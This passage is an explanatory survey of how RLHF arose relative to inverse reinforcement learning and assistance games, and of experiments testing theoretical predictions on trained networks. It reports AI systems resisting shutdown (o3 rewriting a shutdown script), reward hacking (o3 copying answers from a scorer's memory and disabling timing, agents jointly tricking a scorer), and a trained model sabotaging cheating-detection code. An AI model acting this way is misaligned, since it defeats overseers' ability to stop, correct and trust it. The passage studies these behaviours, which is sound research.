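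An older approach asks people for scores. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had a person watch an agent play Tetris and reward or punish what it did. The agent learned to predict these rewards and chose the actions with the highest predictions. By its third game it cleared more than 50 lines on average, learning about ten times as fast as the best agents that learned without a trainer. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) motivated this work by noting that trial and error is expensive in areas like driving and financial investment. Researchers with no apparent interest in catastrophe were therefore training agents on a learned model of human approval nine years before the Atari experiments.

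The comparison formula has the same form as the softmax rule in IRL, but this is not good evidence that it came from IRL. Christiano and colleagues traced it to Bradley and Terry's 1952 statistical model for ranking things by pairwise comparison, and to the psychologists Luce and Shepard's work on choice. They compared it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The softmax rule in IRL also goes back to Luce, so the two formulas are better seen as having a common source than as one deriving from the other.

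"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used a reward model that kept changing during training, so it needed a learning algorithm that could tolerate those changes. It used policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, partly because Ho and Ermon had used them successfully in 2016 for imitation learning, which is closely related to IRL. The paper also cited Finn and colleagues as part of the same trend towards learning rewards with large networks.

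Christiano and colleagues discuss CIRL in one short paragraph, where they write that their work "could also be seen" as an instance of it in which the human can act only by stating preferences. This is true, but the resemblance is loose. Their agent assigns no probabilities to what the human might value and does not treat her answers as an attempt to teach it. The algorithm doesn't use the imaginary coordinator or any other result from the CIRL paper, so someone who had never read that paper could have written the same program.

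Citations are an imperfect guide to influence, because researchers cite work not only to acknowledge a debt but also to satisfy reviewers, distinguish their own contribution or be polite to colleagues. The phrase "we follow this approach" is much stronger evidence than a name in a list. Some influences, such as a conversation or a course taken years earlier, leave no citation. Christiano had been a graduate student at Berkeley, where Russell and Abbeel taught, and Orseau and Evans read drafts of the 2017 paper. IRL may also have had an indirect influence, since Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag cited Ng and Russell as well as Abbeel and Ng. But the parts of the algorithm are easier to trace than the thinking of the people who assembled it, and most of those parts came from outside IRL.

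### Christiano's doubts about IRL

Christiano had written about both approaches before the 2017 paper. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he called inferring people's preferences from what they say and do a particularly promising angle on AI safety, but argued that it depended on an unsolved problem. Even a computer with unlimited power and a complete table of what a person would do in every possible situation could not work out what she wants unless it knew which of her actions were mistakes. A more accurate model of her behaviour would not help, because a perfect one would only reproduce the mistakes. Simple assumptions about error might be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

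Evans and colleagues had this difficulty with their imaginary diners. Christiano proposed instead to ask people to judge what a machine does. His early post *Efficient feedback*, on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes most of the later design. An "evaluator" learns to predict human ratings while a second system trains on its predictions, and the human concentrates on the most informative cases. Christiano suggested that comparisons might work better than scores, because people may become stricter as the system improves. He compared the proposal to existing research on learning from limited data and did not mention IRL.

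The motive was explicitly safety. Christiano held a $50,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute for research on human oversight. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, describes an example from this research in which a phone interrupts a call with a calendar reminder, is unsure whether this was right, and sends the case to a human evaluator. Oversight would be harder once machines understood the consequences of their actions better than their evaluators did, and Christiano proposed that people could use weaker AI systems to help them judge stronger ones. In slides from January 2017, Christiano (2017) listed imitation, expert feedback and IRL as three possible ways to train the first, weak agent in such a series. IRL was therefore one of several options in his plans, and he built a different one.

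His objection to IRL still partly applies when people are asked for judgements, because the 2017 method also makes an assumption about human error, that people are usually right and their mistakes are random. If they consistently prefer clips that only look good, the reward model will learn the same preference.

In 2018, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* extended the method by combining comparisons with expert play, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed learned rewards as a general approach to making agents do what their users intend. OpenAI finished its first project applying the method to language models in 2019. In 2022, it used the method to train models to follow instructions, shortly before it released ChatGPT. The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

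Chatbot training also uses demonstrations. Before RLHF, companies usually train a model to copy good answers written by people, a step called supervised fine-tuning. This is the part of the process that most resembles IRL, but it lacks IRL's defining step because it doesn't try to infer the reward behind the answers.

### CIRL on a larger scale

Researchers at Berkeley kept working on CIRL, now usually called "assistance games". For years their examples were tiny, with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, 2025) presented a much larger one in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A human has a plan for a house, and an assistant that cannot see the plan has to help build it. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are about 10^400 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct block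 and lose a point for each incorrect one.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried to train an assistant that helps a human build a house using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it failed. An assistant that places a block correctly with probability p earns 2p − 1 points on average. Early in training, it cannot predict the house's design well, so p is well below one half and the safest policy is to do nothing. The basic version built about 0 per cent of the house. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, along with other changes, raised this to 7 per cent. But Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this reward could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from placing blocks that the assistant could place itself.

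Their own algorithm separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which uses a deep network to guide a search through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and the winning condition, but an assistant isn't told the goal or what the human will do next, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained the network to predict both. For every position in the space, the network gives a probability for each type of block, which the search uses to estimate the reward for a possible action. In the same test, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the number of blocks the simulated human had to place or break from 200 to 158.

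The assistant also needs a realistic model of the human to train with. Simulated humans trained only to maximise reward, including one that approximated the softmax rule, predicted real people's actions poorly. One finished 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, compared with 25 per cent for real people. A model that combined planning with imitation of recorded players came much closer, at 26 per cent. The rational human assumed in much IRL theory was therefore a poor training partner, and the researchers had to record people playing, though 18 games by five players were enough.

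Finally, they compared their assistant with two others that were trained roughly like language models. One learned to predict a builder's next action, like a code-completion program. The other was trained further to imitate an expert assistant, as in supervised fine-tuning. The first two columns of figures come from games with a simulated human, and the ratings, on a five-point scale, come from real players.

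| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks the human placed or broke | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the builder | 2.3% | 240 | Not tested |
| Further trained to imitate an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Players were impressed that the assistant learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one or two blocks, it removed the rest of the extra blocks, although nobody had programmed it to do so. CIRL was supposed to produce this kind of behaviour.

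However, the experiment does not show that CIRL is better than RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not test RLHF. Their reason was that people would find it hard to judge single actions, such as a step to the left or a step up, out of context. This is a fair point about the way companies apply RLHF to chatbots, where people compare single replies. But Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem in 2017 by showing people clips, and researchers could probably do the same in Minecraft.

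Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF can teach a chatbot to deceive people, because it rewards answers that people rate highly even when those people are wrong, and that it gives the chatbot little reason to ask what a user means. Laidlaw and colleagues left an assistance game for language models to future work. In their sketch, one language model would play the user, and a second, which knew the user's task, would decide whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then gain little from fooling the user, but the method would depend heavily on how well the second model judged.

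### IRL applied to language models

IRL has recently come back into use. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe writing text as a reinforcement learning problem in which only the reward is missing. The state is the text so far, each action adds a word or part of a word, and the result of each action is certain. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so researchers have to learn the reward from human data, which Sun and van der Schaar treat as a form of IRL.

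This is a reasonable way to organise the subject, and it may help researchers transfer ideas between the two areas. Before RLHF was applied to language models, the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) had already described preference learning as using preferences to infer a hidden human reward, "as in IRL". But a classification made in 2019 or 2025 cannot show where a method from 2017 came from. Sun and van der Schaar also separate the two in their table of problem types, where inverse reinforcement learning uses recorded behaviour and RLHF belongs under learning from preferences.

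Others have applied IRL in its original sense, learning a reward from demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy an expert's reasoning, and the model may do badly once it makes a mistake that the expert never made. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that instead learns a reward from the expert's reasoning and trains the model on that reward. On tests of mathematics, general knowledge and medicine, the method did better than supervised fine-tuning in most settings. Using the learned reward to choose among several answers from a model raised the share of correct first choices by up to 17.4 percentage points. The reward could also be used to locate the faulty step in a chain of reasoning, with an accuracy of up to 86.1 per cent.

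*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes a related method in which a judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, and its verdict is the only reward. The judge and the model train together because a fixed judge becomes unreliable as the model's answers change, much as the early reward model did in Pong. The paper's survey of earlier work traces the use of demonstrations back to Ng and Russell, and covers RLHF separately, starting with Christiano and colleagues. If IRL becomes a standard way to train language models, it will have done so after RLHF and mostly through a separate line of research.

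### The problem and the method

The 2017 paper partly supports the view that early theory supplied the problem and practitioners supplied the method. Christiano and colleagues introduced their work with the concern that a system may optimise a simple reward without doing what people want, and they cited Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Christiano, Leike, Legg and Amodei had all shown concern about AI risk before they wrote the paper. But their concern about rewards came more from arguments about misspecified goals than from IRL, which was another attempt to solve the same problem.

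The other reading is that RLHF would have arrived anyway. Knox and Stone, Akrour's group and Wilson's group had published the main ideas by 2012, for ordinary engineering reasons. In September 2017, three months after Christiano and colleagues published their paper, Stone and three other researchers published an extension of his and Knox's method, aiming to make agents learn faster. Companies with language models to sell would have had a strong commercial reason to find a way to train them on users' judgements. Christiano thinks somebody would have developed RLHF eventually, and that the benefit of doing it early was to start sooner on the harder problems.

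The second reading is probably right about the method, but concern about AI risk still mattered. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to, and many alignment researchers, thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. The people who showed it was practical on modern deep networks were worried about AI risk, which gave them a reason to try it before it was profitable. They may have brought RLHF forward by a few years, though nobody can measure this. IRL deserves much less of the credit, since Christiano had considered it and chosen something else.

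## Whether predictions about idealised learners held for trained networks

The mathematics of idealised learners contributed little to how companies now train chatbots, but it could still have correctly predicted how trained networks would behave. Since 2017, researchers have put networks in several of the situations the theorists described. Some of the predictions came true, though not always for the reasons the theorists gave.

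### An off switch for deep networks

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, but their proof covered only learners that store a separate value for each state and action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), by a DeepMind team that included Orseau, tested safe interruptibility on deep networks.

Their agent crosses a small grid that represents a warehouse. It loses one point per step and gains 50 when it reaches the goal. The direct route passes through a square where an interruption stops the agent half the time, and it then has to stay there until the episode ends at 100 steps. A detour leads over a button that disables the interruptions. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same grid, puts the direct route at 8 steps and the detour at 12. The returns are therefore

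direct route, no interruption: 50 − 8 = 42

direct route, on average: 0.5 · 42 + 0.5 · (−100) = −29

detour to the button: 50 − 12 = 38

An agent that maximises its average reward should press the button that disables interruptions. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that does not take interruptions into account when choosing its actions, so their hidden safety score counts only uninterrupted episodes. In those episodes, the direct route scores four points more than the route via the button.

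"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two agents. Rainbow, an improved version of DeepMind's Atari agent, uses Q-learning, so its target contains the value of the best next action whether or not the agent gets to take it. A2C adjusts its policy directly, using the results of its own recent behaviour. According to the theory, interruptions should not affect the behaviour Rainbow learns, but A2C should learn to prevent them. As predicted, A2C learned to press a button that disabled the interruptions, and Rainbow did not.

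The result depended on which action Rainbow learned from. During an interruption, the agent might try to move left, but the environment replaces this with a move up, which leaves the agent where it is. Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from the move up. If it had learned from the attempted move left, it would have found that moving left often fails, and it would have valued the whole route less. The theory traced the problem to the difference between what an agent chooses and what it is forced to do, so the researchers could use it to identify the relevant line of code.

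Rainbow and A2C differ in many other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the cause. Leike and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in another grid, which contains a glass of whisky that gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random. They ran Rainbow once with its usual Q-learning target and once with Sarsa's. The agent drank the whisky and did badly with the Q-learning target, but learned to walk around it with Sarsa's. Q-learning assumes that the agent will act perfectly from the next step on, so it does not account for later random moves or interruptions.

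The networks Leike and colleagues trained were small, with two hidden layers of 100 units, and an agent can visit every square of a tiny grid many times in a million steps. The theorem's conditions therefore nearly held. Leike and colleagues also discarded the worst quarter of their runs because A2C was unstable. They showed that the distinction between the two kinds of learning can still hold when a network replaces the table, but not that it would hold in a game as large as Breakout.

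### Shutdown and language models

The best-known recent experiments on shutdown come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. In them, a language model works through maths problems on a computer and is told partway through that asking for the next problem will shut the machine down. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions did not tell it to allow the shutdown. It still did so in 7 of 100 runs when explicitly told to allow it.

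Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to find out why in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The team rebuilt the test, changed the instructions, and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each version. It counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem straight away. Trying to save its answers or looking at the shutdown script counted as failure, so the figures are not comparable with Palisade's.

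| Situation | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Warning, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with notice that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

When the model had received a warning and still failed to comply, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89 per cent of these cases, the reasoning also mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. The team concluded that the model had two conflicting instructions and no clear sense of which took priority. The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and in a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

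Palisade also tried clearer prompts, which reduced resistance without ending it. Google DeepMind's team confirmed this when it tested Palisade's wording. A participant in a one-week project published by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, later repeated both experiments on o4-mini. The model interfered with the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's prompts and in none with Google DeepMind's. Zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, so the model could still resist occasionally with Google DeepMind's prompts.

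Some readers thought Google DeepMind had explained the behaviour without answering the concern. One commenter said that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what the old instrumental convergence argument predicts. The argument is that very different goals give an agent reasons to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on. An instruction can block one such step, but nobody can list them all in advance. A defender of the study thought the experiments showed only narrow reasoning about a particular unfinished task, not a general tendency to stay in operation that a model might acquire in training. The commenter replied that he had only ever meant the narrow reasoning, and that a more capable model would notice that it applies to many more tasks.

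They agreed on the test results but disagreed about what will happen as models improve. The commenter is right that a survival instinct was never part of the argument. But an agent that stops resisting when someone clarifies its instructions is a much milder problem than the one described in *Superintelligence*, and the experiments don't show that this will change.

The tests on language models also do not support Orseau and Armstrong's theorem, which concerns agents that learn from being interrupted. The models were not learning during the tests, since their weights did not change. The models' resistance came from reasoning about a task, which has little to do with the difference between A2C's and Rainbow's update rules.

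In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies by how well each measured what it was meant to measure. They called self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points that way but has serious weaknesses, not that it is improbable. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. The review covered models from mid-2025 or earlier, so it cannot establish what newer ones would do.

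### Whether reward is what a trained agent wants

Ring and Orseau argued that a reinforcement learner would use a delusion box to give itself the maximum reward. Bostrom similarly warned in *Superintelligence* that a reinforcement learner would seize control of its reward signal if it could. Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning and was one of McLean's interviewees, came to think that this view is based on a mistake about what reward does.

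In 2022 Turner argued that reward is not the optimisation target of a trained agent. He was mainly discussing policy gradient methods, the family to which A2C belongs. In their simplest form, they change the weights after each action as follows:

change in weights = learning rate · reward · slope of ln P(action) with respect to the weights

Suppose a cleaning robot has a single weight w and picks up a piece of rubbish with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). With w at 0, the probability is one half. The robot picks up the rubbish, and a person presses a button that gives a reward of 1. The slope of the log-probability is 0.5, so with a learning rate of 1 the weight rises to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. The reward made the action more likely, but the robot never received the reward as an input, and nothing in the update gives it the aim of getting more reward. AIXI is different because the reward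 appears in the formula it uses to choose every action.

Turner counted an agent as a reward optimiser if it reliably preferred reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. He gave several reasons to doubt that training usually produces one. Reward arrives together with other things, such as a clean floor, so training that selects for reward also selects for caring about clean floors. A robot that cared about clean floors would have a reason to leave its reward button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of cleaning. The theorems that guarantee convergence to the most rewarding behaviour also require the agent to try everything. People, for example, don't try everything. Most have never taken heroin, however strongly their brains would respond to it, and many avoid it because they can foresee what it would do to them.

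Ring and Orseau's argument remains valid as mathematics, because their reinforcement learner maximises reward by definition. Turner denied that training usually produces such an agent. He accepted that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but saw no reason to think trained agents become more like AIXI as they improve.

*When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted on LessWrong, cites Gwern Branwen's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. For instance, some agents search possible futures for the most rewarding one, and these are much closer to AIXI than the cleaning robot is. The poster asked for proofs or experiments showing how broad the range is, which would be more useful than another general argument.

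Turner later noticed that his reasoning had assumed an agent would know nothing about reward at the start of training and so would have no thoughts about reward to reinforce. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward, including stories about machines that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect ordinary training to produce them by itself.

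### Cheating on tests

In one of the 2017 grids, an agent has to water tomatoes, but its reward depends on how they look, and stepping on a certain square makes them all look watered. Both of the deep networks learned to use the square, which is the behaviour Ring and Orseau had predicted. They could learn this without believing anything about their observations or planning to falsify them. The agent only had to step on the square by chance and collect the reward, and training then made the same move more likely.

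Language models can understand what their users want, which makes their cheating harder to explain in this way. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how recent models cheated on programming and research tasks set by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program whose output would be compared with a correct answer. It found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory, returned that, and disabled the timing so that its program appeared to take almost no time.

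METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its runs on one large set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a second set, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring program there, and on one task it eventually cheated in every run. After o3 had planned to copy the correct answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time.

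Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces some of METR's figures for one task, in which o3 cheated in 16 of 20 runs with the original instructions and 19 of 20 when METR asked for methods that the designer had probably intended. With so few runs, the increase may be chance. When the instructions said that the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

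METR's results are much better evidence that models exploit rewards than that they want them. As METR pointed out, the models receive no reward during an evaluation, so a model that wanted reward and understood this would gain nothing by cheating. METR's explanation is that the models learned to cheat because it brought reward during training, and they carried the habit into tests that resemble training. A model might also have learned to value high scores, or might have mistaken the test for training, and it would behave the same way. Reading its reasoning does not settle the matter, since "reward" may be shorthand for doing well. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to offer a model the choice in Turner's definition in many different settings.

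In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on the 2017 grids. GPT-5-mini scored 13.3 on the visible reward for watering tomatoes and 3.4 on the hidden measure of whether it had done the task. In another grid, based on a boat race, it stepped back and forth over one rewarded square, much as OpenAI's boat had circled its lagoon. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, the gap between the two scores grew. The models were already competent enough to find a behaviour that earned reward early, and they stopped exploring before they found the intended solution.

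There is some evidence that models interfere with the reward itself. Uuk and colleagues cite findings that models can progress from simple cheating to rewriting their own reward function, but at low rates and in artificial settings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which found that OpenAI's agents had worked together for days to trick an evaluation's scorer into accepting false solutions.

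Learning to cheat on one task may change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those methods worked. It learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with imaginary criminals and to pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 per cent of the time.

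One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. If the model had only learned to pursue reward, the instruction should have made little difference, because the rewards were the same. The researchers thought the model had learned to associate cheating with being a bad character, and the instruction broke that association.

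### Imitating a trusted policy

Companies that train chatbots by reinforcement learning usually penalise them for moving too far from the model they started as, called the base model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single choice is

KL = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / β(a) )

Here π(a) is the probability that the trained policy takes action a, and β(a) is the probability that the base model does. If the base model would take an action once in 1,000 times and the trained policy always takes it, the penalty is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The penalty is infinite for an action that the base model would never take. This works rather like MIRI's quantiliser, which also limits how much more likely any action can become.

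*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2024) identified a weakness in this plan. The base model only imitates the people its designers trust, so a system that stays close to the base model may still behave differently from those people. Hutter had invented AIXI, Russell was one of the founders of inverse reinforcement learning, and Bengio was a deep learning pioneer who had played down the danger from AI in 2015.

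Their proof uses an ideal Bayesian imitator with AIXI's preference for short programs. For any hypothesis about how people behave, there is a second hypothesis that they behave the same way until some unprecedented event and afterwards do whatever brings nearly the maximum reward. If the second hypothesis's program is Δ bits longer, it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the first's weight. It keeps that share until the event, because the two make identical predictions up to then. A policy that waits for the event and then pursues reward therefore incurs a total penalty of at most Δ bits, however long it continues. If Δ is 20, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the first's weight, and the penalty is at most 13.9 on the scale used above.

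Δ is small when the event and the reward are easy to describe. More training data would help only if simple new events stopped happening, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur rises extraordinarily slowly. They compared this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

They then looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation while Mixtral wrote the student's, and the agent got more reward the more positive the student's replies were. Mixtral also served as the base model. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for each conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

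With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to stay silent. The student then stayed silent too, and the program that rated the replies gave silence a neutral 0.5. The first few empty lines used up much of the budget, but Mixtral then predicted more empty lines, so further silence used very little. With a budget of 10, the teacher also moved towards silence but could not sustain it throughout. Another language model judged pairs of conversations and chose the untrained teacher over the budget-20 teacher in 89 per cent of them.

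A budget of 10 lets an agent always do something that the base model, Mixtral, does about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues thought that real teachers repeatedly respond to a student's remarks with silence in fewer than one in 22,000 conversations. If they were right, the agent exceeded its limit relative to human behavior even though it stayed within the limit relative to Mixtral.

The experiment's result fits the theory, but Cohen and colleagues wrote that it did not directly validate the theory, because both the base model and the training were too weak. The proof relies on reward-maximising policies being simple. Silence was simple, but not because it was optimal, so the experiment did not test that step. It did show that training can push an imitator into a simple pattern and keep it there with little further penalty for diverging from the base model. Someone who knew only that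 language models tend to continue repetitive text could have predicted this too.

The paper also proposes a solution, an imitator that uses the lowest probability given by any plausible hypothesis and asks a person for help when the hypotheses disagree. The paper proves that with this imitator the limit would hold for the trusted people themselves, but nobody knows how to build a practical version.

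### Correct predictions and correct mechanisms

When a network does what a theory predicted, the theory's explanation may still be wrong. Çağatan and Zhao found a clear example on the off-switch grid. A version of the language model Qwen3 walked into the interruption square and never pressed the button, so it scored 41.3 on the hidden measure, close to the maximum, and counted as safely interruptible. But its reasoning showed no sign that it recognised anything to resist. It took the letter marking the square for an object to collect, and when the interruption stopped it from moving, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

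Unsafe behaviour can also have an unexpected cause. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to copy answers written as if the model's continued operation were worth preserving. One model, acting as a university help-desk assistant, kept recommending that the university keep it running through an account migration, although the user had asked only for a short note about an incident. This looks like the behaviour that theorists derived from goals and planning, but the model could have learned it by imitating text. For a similar reason, *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) warns that a model's choice to keep running does not demonstrate a motive to survive.

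A better test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes too. Leike and colleagues replaced Rainbow's target with Sarsa's and got the difference that the theory of on-policy and off-policy learning implies. Google DeepMind's team changed the priority of two instructions, and the results supported an explanation based on the unfinished task and counted against a fixed desire to survive. The evidence on reward is weaker. Anthropic's researchers changed the meaning of cheating for the model but left the rewards alone, and the behaviour changed, which suggests that a theory based only on reward leaves out something important.

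### Emergent misalignment

The result that Betley and colleagues (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment* was even harder to predict from theory. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained no opinions about people, politics or AI. One member of the group, Owain Evans, had earlier worked on inferring the preferences of imaginary diners.

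The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to someone who had only mentioned being bored. On eight questions that the researchers had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6 per cent, which is probably a better guide to how widespread the effect was.

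Two comparisons helped to narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so additional training on code was not enough to produce it. Training on similarly insecure code did not have the effect either when the user had explained that the code was for a computer security class. The assistant was then helping the user rather than deceiving them. The model had apparently learned something from the deceptive answers about the kind of assistant that would give them, as Anthropic's model later did from cheating.

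It is hard to see how anyone could have derived from AIXI or its relatives that training a network on one subject can alter its answers on others. These agents have a reward or utility function that is fixed at the start or, in Dewey's value learner, changes only according to a rule the designers wrote. Hibbard had also proved that the kind of agent he described would not rewrite its own utility function. In a network, the same weights produce both code and answers about boredom and world government, so training on code can change those answers.

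One can explain the result afterwards in Bayesian terms, by saying that the flawed code raises the probability that the assistant is malicious and that the model answers everything else accordingly. This may be roughly right, but it does not explain why the figure was 20 per cent rather than 2 or 90, or why the effect was weaker in most of the other models that Betley and colleagues tried. They were not looking for the effect, and found it by questioning a model they had already trained.
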